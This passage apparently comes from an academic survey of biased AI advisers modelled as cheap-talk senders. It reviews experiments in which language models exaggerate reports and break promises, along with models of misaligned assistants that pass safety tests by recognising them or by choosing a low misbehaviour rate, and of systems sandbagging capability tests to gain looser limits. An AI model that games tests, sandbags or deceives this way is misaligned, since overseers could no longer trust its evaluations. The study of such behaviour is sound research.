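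Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue that AI advice should be modelled as cheap talk, because a language model speaks after it has seen the relevant facts and can't bind itself to a reporting policy that outsiders have verified. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, assume commitment instead. In their view, a provider commits to a rule for every conversation when it fixes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its responses) and releases the model, and users learn that rule from their own and other people's experience.

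Unlike the expert in a cheap-talk model, an AI system with fixed weights is committed until its next update to one way of reporting, which the committee can learn by repeated testing. If the older system overstates the right answer by exactly 0.1 in a thousand cases where the committee knows the answer, the committee can subtract 0.1 and lose nothing, as long as the weights stay fixed and the real case resembles the tests. But if the developer then trains the system on the decisions the committee made after subtracting 0.1, training will reward it for adding 0.2.

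A rule that everyone can learn also may not be the one an adviser would have promised in advance. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) explain in *The Algorithmic Advantage* why a system that learns by trial and error ends up in cheap talk. The system occasionally tries a different message in some state and uses it more often if it brings a higher payoff. The listener can't tell that this is an experiment, so doesn't react to it. The system also ignores how the change affects its payoffs in other states. An adviser that could commit would take those effects into account, because they are the reason to promise honesty.

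### When the committee knows which way the adviser leans

If the bias is known and the adviser can't commit, the main danger is vagueness. In the equilibrium with "low" and "high", the committee interprets both words correctly, and its loss comes from what the adviser leaves out. A statement like "the tests raised no major concerns" could be true whether the right level of access is 0.35 or 0.95. Auditors who check only for false statements would find nothing wrong with it.

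As with the farm subsidies, the committee learns most when the adviser recommends something against its own bias, which here means very little access.

Bias can make an adviser vague, but developers often train AI systems to give specific answers, which may rule out vagueness. An adviser that has to name a figure can inflate it instead. A committee that knows the bias can correct the figure, but a reader who takes it literally will be misled.

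### What good conduct in tests proves

In the earlier friend-and-enemy example, an enemy told the truth through a dozen small decisions because a large one was coming. A misaligned system has a similar reason to behave well in a safety test, since it may gain nothing by misbehaving and lose the chance to be deployed. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a coding assistant that must pass 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses. The company initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and releases it only if no test reveals deliberately insecure code.

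| A misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| misbehaves 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | less than 1 in 20,000 |
| recognizes every test and behaves well in it | 100% | 50% |
| can't tell tests from real use and chooses its best rate of misbehavior | 37% | 27% |

The last figure in the bottom row follows from Bayes' rule. In that row, the assistant gains nothing from writing secure code, and the rate of misbehavior that is best for it is about one time in a thousand. If it passes, it will insert about ten security flaws in 10,000 uses, although it would prefer to insert one every time. Tests that the assistant can't recognize therefore catch many misaligned systems and restrain the others. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) reports that in a 2024 model by Eric Chen and co-authors,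 enough tests of this kind give the principal the best possible outcome, provided that the AI has imperfect recall.

More tests don't always help if the assistant can sometimes tell whether it is in a test or in real use. If real use often contains an unmistakable clue that no test could include, such as a reply that only a live outside system could have sent, the assistant can behave well until it sees the clue, and no number of tests will expose it. If clues appear mainly in tests, the assistant does better to misbehave when it sees none, and more tests can affect the chance of catching it.

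A long record of good advice on minor questions should reassure the safety committee only if the adviser couldn't tell that the questions were minor. A clean record is even weaker evidence if the evaluator can't recognize every kind of harm. Kovařík and colleagues model an assistant that can also cause harm while appearing to behave well. In this model, a misaligned assistant never fully complies, and tests can catch only its open misbehavior. The researchers stress that all of their models are simplified illustrations.

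### Limiting what a possible enemy can influence

When the adviser's bias is unknown, false advice can succeed. Fudenberg and Liang study an AI that either shares the goals of the person it advises or wants the exact opposite. They ask how much information that person should give the AI, since more information makes an aligned AI more useful and an opposed one more dangerous.

Their example is a hospital considering a risky treatment. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each patient it treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each patient it leaves untreated. It knows from past data that 30 per cent of patients need the treatment. It tells the AI which 10 per cent of patients share another trait, and asks how that trait relates to need. The AI may lie, but its answer has to fit the known overall rate of 30 per cent.

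At best, all of the patients in the small group need treatment and the AI says so, which gains the hospital 0.10 per patient overall. At worst, none of them need it but the AI claims that they all do, and the hospital loses 0.10. The AI can't get the other 90 per cent treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which would make the total at least 45 per cent. The hospital can enlarge the small group to as much as 30 per cent of patients, which increases the possible gain and loss equally. It should therefore choose 30 per cent if it thinks the AI is more likely to be a friend than an enemy, and otherwise tell the AI nothing.

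An enemy has more room to lie when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose 40 per cent need it, and the new fact divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. The smaller group may contain exactly the patients who need treatment. The enemy can claim that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two-thirds of the larger group do, which keeps the total at 40 per cent. The hospital then treats the larger group, where nobody needs it, and loses 0.60. A fact that singles out slightly less than 20 per cent of patients prevents this.

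| Chance that the AI is an enemy | Share of patients to single out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 40% | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| between 1/3 and 1/2 | just under 20% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| above 1/2 | none | 0 | 0 |

Fudenberg and Liang's main theorems extend this to a population with many subgroups. As the hospital becomes more suspicious, it restricts the AI one subgroup at a time. Among subgroups where between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, it starts with those where that share is furthest from half. Once the AI is more likely to be an enemy than a friend, the hospital stops using it altogether.

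The theorems assume that the historical data are reliable and that the adviser is an enemy who knows the whole truth and wants only harm. The worst case also assumes that the new fact relates to need in the most damaging way possible. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 is far less dangerous. The theorems also assume only one round of advice, so the AI has no reputation to protect. A body can limit the damage by checking an adviser's claims against totals it already knows and by capping the share of cases that the advice can change.

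### Copies of one model and rival models

A second expert helps because its bias or errors differ from the first expert's. Copies of one model offer neither advantage. If the safety committee consults five copies of the older system, all five will lean toward more access by 0.1 and will probably make many of the same mistakes. The committee could in theory keep them honest by acting on the lowest report, but copies that reason alike would inflate their reports by the same amount without having to collude.

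Models from rival providers can do better. Collina and colleagues prove that competition can protect a user even if every model is badly misaligned, as long as some weighted average of the models' goals is close to the user's. Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's goals include both good treatment and promoting its sponsor's drug, and the promotional goals cancel out when averaged across the companies.

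Suppose drug A is better for 60 per cent of patients and drug B for the rest. Each model gains 1 when the patient gets the better drug and 2 when the patient gets its sponsor's drug. The models can identify the better drug, but the doctor can't.

| Outcome | Model A gains | Model B gains | Doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor always prescribes A | 2.6 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Doctor learns which drug is better | 2.2 | 1.8 | 100% |

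If model A is the only adviser, its provider will design it to reveal nothing. Adding a second copy of model A changes nothing, because its gain is also higher when the doctor always prescribes A. With model B in the market, the two models' gains add up to 2 plus twice the doctor's accuracy. If the doctor is sometimes wrong, the total is below 4, so at least one model's gain is lower than in the bottom row. Its provider would gain by switching to a model that reveals the truth. The doctor therefore learns the truth in every equilibrium.

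Collina and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this argument. Suppose a weighted average of the models' payoffs, plus a constant, is never more than ε away from the user's payoff. If a single model could teach the user the best action, then in any equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. They prove similar results for a user with limited rationality, and for one who tries all the models and then signs up with the best.

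The result depends on each model being committed to a rule for what it will report before it sees the patient's case. If the drug companies' models chose what to say after seeing each case, each would recommend its own sponsor's drug every time, and the doctor would learn nothing useful. The theorem also gives little protection against a bias that all the models share. If both companies would rather sell any drug than have the doctor recommend rest, that preference doesn't cancel out.

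Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under up to 100 rewordings of one prompt. The original prompt stood in for the user. The best weighted combination of rewordings matched the original much better than any single rewording did, which supports the idea that independent errors average out. But the rewordings all started from the user's own prompt, so the test doesn't cover the case where every model has learned the same wrong goal.

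### Overruling an adviser or learning from it

At a bias of 0.1, a deciding body loses about a third as much by delegating as by direct talk, but only if it doesn't overrule the expert afterwards. This creates a problem for human oversight of AI, because the right to overrule is the main protection against a bias that turns out to be large. If the safety committee thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the bias is 0.5, it expects to lose more from unlimited delegation than from direct talk with an adviser whose bias is known to be 0.1.

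Herrmann and colleagues similarly distinguish delegating everything from delegating particular kinds of decisions. They prove that a person should hand over every possible decision only to a system whose preferences she would share once she learned what it believed and wanted. If she and the system would still disagree about even one pair of options, she would lose by letting it choose between them. Delegating some kinds of decisions can make sense even if the system is substantially misaligned, provided it is accurate enough or can do things that she can't. But greater abilities also change which decisions arise. An AI negotiator might get into high-stakes bargaining that its owner would never have faced, so she has to compare the decisions it would face with those she would face herself.

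A ceiling on an AI system's choices might be a limit on its spending or its use of tools. Developers often set such limits after testing what a system can do. Bergemann and colleagues examine what happens if the system underperforms on purpose, which they call *sandbagging*. A system can appear less capable than it is, but not more capable.

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether it has a weaker system with a bias of 0.05 or a stronger one with a bias of 0.2. It would like to set a ceiling of 0.95 for the weaker system and 0.80 for the stronger one. If it used a capability test to tell them apart, the stronger system would fail deliberately to get the looser limit. If the two are equally likely, the developer does best to ignore the test and set one ceiling of about 0.85. If the stronger system is instead the less biased one, testing works perfectly, because only the system that should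 get the looser limit can pass. Capability tests are therefore least useful for setting limits if systems become more misaligned as they become more capable.

Bergemann and colleagues also find that a weak AI monitor could steer a stronger system to the human's preferred action by setting the stronger system's rewards, even if both are biased. This works only if the monitor can observe the stronger system's bias and the rewards determine what that system does. These conditions are demanding, and the paper is preliminary.

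*Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) finds that a deciding body can benefit from committing only partly to a fixed procedure and leaving some room for human judgment. A person with discretion can discipline what an informed agent reveals to an automated system. Some freedom to overrule may therefore improve the information the body receives, whereas in the earlier models it mostly does harm.

### Systems that never reach equilibrium

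These predictions may not hold for trained systems, which needn't play equilibrium strategies. A language model may never have been trained against listeners who discount what it says. Hasani Balyani and colleagues find that models given the expert's role mostly state the true value plus their bias, which can't be an equilibrium because a listener could subtract the bias.

In a partial reply, Calvano and colleagues simulate a simple learning program whose messages have no set meaning at the start and which repeats whatever has worked. It sees one of 21 evenly spaced states and sends one of 21 messages. The listener always knows how the program currently chooses its messages and responds as well as possible. When the program and the listener have the same goal, the program learns to achieve at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication, even if it starts by babbling.

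Calvano and colleagues prove that the program can't converge on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria once its bias exceeds half the distance between neighboring states, or 0.025 here. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it keeps exaggerating. In each low state, it learns to send the message it had used for a higher one, and the listener adjusts. Eventually the program stops using the lowest message, so the listener associates that message with an average state. The program then starts using it for states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

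On average, both sides do better during these cycles than in the best equilibrium. A learning system can therefore convey more than the finest partition allows. But this result assumes the listener understands the program's language at every moment. A committee that learned the language a few updates ago would misread the messages, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that slow listeners would learn less. Their program is also far simpler than a language model, which starts with the ordinary meanings of words. They report similar patterns when departing from literal meanings carries a small penalty, or when some listeners take messages at face value.

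In this setting, the program is no longer limited to two messages at a bias of 0.1, but welcome and unwelcome reports still differ. The program reveals low states almost exactly and uses the same message for many high ones, much as experts do in Kartik's model of costly lying.

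## How language models behave as biased advisers in tests

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models, instead of a simple learning program, in the expert's role and compared the models' messages with Crawford and Sobel's intervals.

Each prompt gave the model the state to six decimal places, the bias and a payoff rule, and asked for one short message. The researchers drew 200 states at random between 0 and 1 and used the same ones at biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. They began with four models and three versions of the prompt. One version was neutral, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and the third said accurate and honest communication was important. They later added two more prompts and four *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before they answer. They collected 39,569 messages in total.

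### The truth plus the bias

When the bias was zero, every model reported the exact state. Otherwise, the models mostly reported the state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With a bias of 0.12, a typical report for a state of 0.30 would be 0.42.

To measure how much the messages conveyed, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated how much a message reduced uncertainty about which bin held the state. A score of 1 means the message identifies the bin, and 0 means it doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. The equilibrium columns in the table refer to the finest partition.

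| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information observed | Model's loss in equilibrium | Model's median loss observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The observed information scores leave out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16 per cent of its replies. As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But at a bias of 0.12 they still conveyed more than four times as much information as in equilibrium. Subtracting the square of the bias from the model's median loss at that bias suggests that the listener lost about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in equilibrium.

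The models generally added their bias to their messages, and it made little difference whether the prompt told them to maximize their payoff or stressed accuracy and honesty. Their messages were therefore very informative but, taken literally, mostly false.

### Whether the models can work out the intervals

In a further test, the researchers told each model how many intervals the finest partition has at its bias and checked whether the model's message named one of the correct intervals, to within 0.005. As a control, they repeated the test with a number two higher, which no equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.12, for example, the finest partition has two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. A model told to use four couldn't have found a valid partition, because the formula gives the first interval a length of −0.47.

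The table shows how often each model named an interval from the true partition. The ranges cover the four positive biases.

| Model | With the correct hint | With the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.5% or less | 0% |

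Only the first four, the reasoning models, could state the correct intervals. With the correct hint and a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed two boundaries at about 0.180 and 0.512, almost exactly the theoretical values. The partition's remaining boundary, at 0.01, didn't show up in its messages, but only about two of the 200 states lay below it.

The wrong hint was meant to show whether a model was calculating the intervals or just following the instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the number it was given and named an interval from the true partition. GPT-5.5 followed the hint and sent labels such as "Interval 9". It may have been able to calculate the intervals but followed the hint anyway, or it may only have been able to fill in a partition when given a workable number.

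Even Gemini's answers don't prove that it derived the partition from the payoffs. The hint told the models that the equilibrium consists of intervals, and the formula for the boundaries is standard and probably appears in their training data. The test does show that the reasoning models could produce the equilibrium messages with the hint, but none of them used the partition without it. Misunderstanding the game doesn't explain this, because the reasoning models correctly identified which action each side wanted 41 times out of 45 when asked. The other models did so 39 times out of 60.

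### An error in reading the messages

The researchers almost reached a different conclusion because their original program misread some messages. It took the first number in each message and used a straight line to convert it into an estimate of the state. This worked for messages such as "0.42". But with the hints, some models wrote "Interval 7", which the program read as 7, while others wrote "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", which it read as 0.51. It then treated both numbers as if they were on the same scale.

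At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact seven-interval partition in 80 per cent of its messages, but the program reported only two intervals and an information score of 0.170. The researchers then changed the program to treat each kind of message separately, using the midpoint when a message named an interval. The corrected program found six intervals and a score of 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529.

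A second error would have hidden the partition anyway. The method for counting intervals added a penalty of 5.3 for each one, to avoid mistaking noise for a boundary. But the squared variation across all 200 states was only about 17, and two equal intervals account for three-quarters of it. The remaining 4 or so is less than the penalty for a third interval, so the method could report at most two, whatever the models' output.

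The results in the hint table don't depend on either method, because they come from checking the intervals the models wrote down. The researchers recommend this kind of direct check for any test that relies on a fitted decoder. A third decoder, which turned each message into a numerical summary of its wording, couldn't recover the value of a number at all, so it made almost complete revelation look like babbling.

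### A listener who already knows the bias

The test's listener was also a program. For each model, bias and prompt, it learned to estimate the state from messages whose true states it had been given. If a model always added 0.12, the listener learned to subtract 0.12, so consistent exaggeration couldn't mislead it.

The model couldn't gain from being vague, because its expected loss was the listener's loss plus b². Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that the correct hint increased the model's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. They acknowledge that the experiment can't show how the models would behave if being vague reduced their loss.

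The test in effect treats the model as an expert who has committed to a reporting rule. Such an expert does best by revealing everything, and these models revealed nearly everything, so it is hard to interpret their behavior as a failure to act strategically.

The payoffs are very different if the listener takes the number at face value. The next table compares three cases at a bias of 0.12, assuming that the model may name figures above 1 but the listener can't choose an action above 1.

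| Model's message | What the listener does | Listener's loss | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| state plus 0.12 | subtracts 0.12 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| state plus 0.12 | takes it at face value | 0.0132 | 0.0006 |
| the correct interval | chooses its midpoint | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |

In the middle row, the model gets the action it wants in every state up to 0.88. Above that, the action it wants is outside the scale. The outcome is almost the same as if the listener had delegated the decision to the model, so even this trusting listener loses less than one who receives an accurate but vague interval.

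The prompts did not specify whether the listener knew the bias. Adding exactly b would have made sense on the assumption that the listener did not know it. The students in Cai and Wang's experiment who added their bias to the truth reasoned the same way. A simpler possibility is that the models just named their preferred action, which is the state plus b under the payoff rule.

The size of the exaggeration also gives some evidence about whether the models avoid false statements. Suppose a model with bias b reports as if the listener will take its claim literally, and it bears a penalty of k times the square of the misstatement. Its best exaggeration is then b/(1 + k), or 0.096 when b = 0.12 and k = 0.25. The models exaggerated by the full bias, so their reports show no sign of a penalty for lying. This could be because the prompt presented the task as a game, in which a false claim may seem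 like an ordinary move.

*Truth and Deception* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates a cost of lying from a cost of deceiving. A sender bears the cost of lying when its report differs from what it knows, and the cost of deceiving when the listener ends up with a different belief from the sender's. A model that reports 0.42 for a state of 0.30 lies whether or not the listener subtracts the bias, but it deceives only a listener who doesn't. Models with a cost of deceiving but no cost of lying might therefore behave as the tested models did if they expected the listener to correct for the bias.

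Someone who asks a model a single question is closer to the trusting listener, because they have no past estimates to learn from and may not know that the model is biased.

### Programs trained inside the game

In an earlier study, *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simpler programs, an expert and a listener, learn to communicate by playing the game together. The state could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and the expert had six messages with no set meaning. The expert kept a running estimate of the reward from each message in each state, and the listener did the same for each action after each message. Both usually chose the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another, less often as time went on. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

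The programs usually settled on an equilibrium or very close to one. On average, neither side could have gained more than about 0.001 by changing its strategy alone. With biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above 0.3, babbling was the only equilibrium.

With smaller biases, the programs communicated less than they could have. The possible states were far enough apart that full honesty was an equilibrium at any bias below 0.1, but they learned it only when the bias was almost zero. When the bias reached about 0.05, they dropped to the coarser equilibrium that is the best available for biases just above 0.1. More experimentation during training brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

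These results held when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of states, the number of messages and the payoff formulas, with one exception. When low states were more likely than high ones, the listener sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the expert. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this. They also suggest that their programs resemble people, who they say tend to reveal slightly less than in the best equilibrium, but Cai and Wang, whom they cite for this, found that people reveal more.

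The biased program that Calvano and colleagues later simulated never settled in this way. One likely reason is that their listener always knew the program's current behavior, whereas Condorelli and Furlan's listener had to learn it. Calvano and colleagues also used more states and never let the experimenting stop completely, which may also have contributed.

The tests showed a trade-off for designers who don't know whether a program's goals match the listener's. Reducing experimentation very slowly nearly always leads to full honesty if the goals match, but reducing it too slowly lowers the expert's own payoff if they don't. When some listeners took messages at face value, the programs tended to adopt the messages' ordinary meanings.

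The language models never adjusted to their listener because they sent their messages without learning what the listener did. Training a language model on the responses of real users could bring its behavior closer to either set of simulations, depending partly on how quickly those users learned to discount its claims.

### False reports and broken announcements

Many other tests of deception in language models concern what a model will do rather than what it knows, and the two can be easy to confuse. "I've decided to choose B" is a false report if the model has already chosen A, while "I will choose B" is a promise that the model may later keep or break. A model that breaks promises may still report facts accurately, and the reverse is also possible.

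*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) tests 18 models in games with two players and two moves each, where a model can sometimes gain by misleading the other player about its own move. The experiment varies the payoffs, when the model sends its message, and whether the prompt warns against deception.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models would depart from their own public announcements in six well-known games. In one game, each player decides how many fish to take from a lake, and the stock collapses if the total catch is too large. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. In games with only two possible moves, when they could gain by departing, they did so more than 70 per cent of the time. In most of these cases, the models' written reasoning showed no awareness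 of breaking a promise.

But the researchers had assigned these promises to the models, so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own. That isn't certain, because a model might treat a promise it didn't write as background information. This could also explain why so few models mentioned breaking a promise.

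When the researchers calculated whether a model would gain by deviating from its announced move, they also held the other players to their announced moves. A model could therefore gain by changing its move even if nobody had believed its announcement. The experiment measures how willing a model is to depart from an announced plan, whereas a biased adviser can gain only by changing what its listener believes.

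*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested models that made their own promises. In each round, five models received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a model got back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributed. A promise counted as broken if the contribution differed from the promised amount by more than 5 tokens or 25 per cent.

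When models could send one another public messages, the share of decisions in which a model contributed something rose from 59 to 92 per cent. However, Qwen Plus broke a third of its promises in that setting. An appointed or elected manager who could punish members made Qwen Plus contribute more often but didn't stop it from breaking promises.

The rules also affected models that had seemed honest. When the manager could punish members anonymously, most models broke more promises, and GPT-4o's rate rose from zero to 2.4 per cent. When the manager's job came with a salary, several models that had never offered private deals began offering them to win or keep it. These findings suggest that a model that behaves well under one set of rules may not do so under another, but they are little evidence of whether a model would misreport a fact to the group.

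Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, let pairs of small models exchange one-sentence messages before each move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In most comparisons, the rate of cooperation changed more smoothly from round to round when the models could talk. This shows that the models behaved more predictably, but it doesn't show whether their messages were true.

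### When people receive the advice

Tests with human listeners can show whether people correct for an adviser's bias, as the simulated listener did. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* offers some evidence on how much people respond to advice at all. In that 2026 experiment, people made decisions with real payoffs after talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant or receiving no advice. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed their decisions.

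That result doesn't show that people are safe from a biased adviser, because the conversations were about the participants' own decisions and the adviser had no private fact that they needed. A 2024 experiment by Leib and co-authors, which the paper cites, found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 414 people, in groups of three, had to choose a job candidate. Each member had only part of the relevant information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Some groups had a language model that helped the whole group, some had one that helped members individually, and some had no help. The model was meant to improve the discussion, for example by summarizing it, and to leave the judgment to the members.

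The researchers could easily turn this into a test of biased advice by giving the model all the facts and a reason to favor one candidate, then varying whether the members knew about that reason. To test Schnakenberg's result that truthful advice can harm voters, they would also need to give the members conflicting interests. Checking for false statements wouldn't detect this harm.
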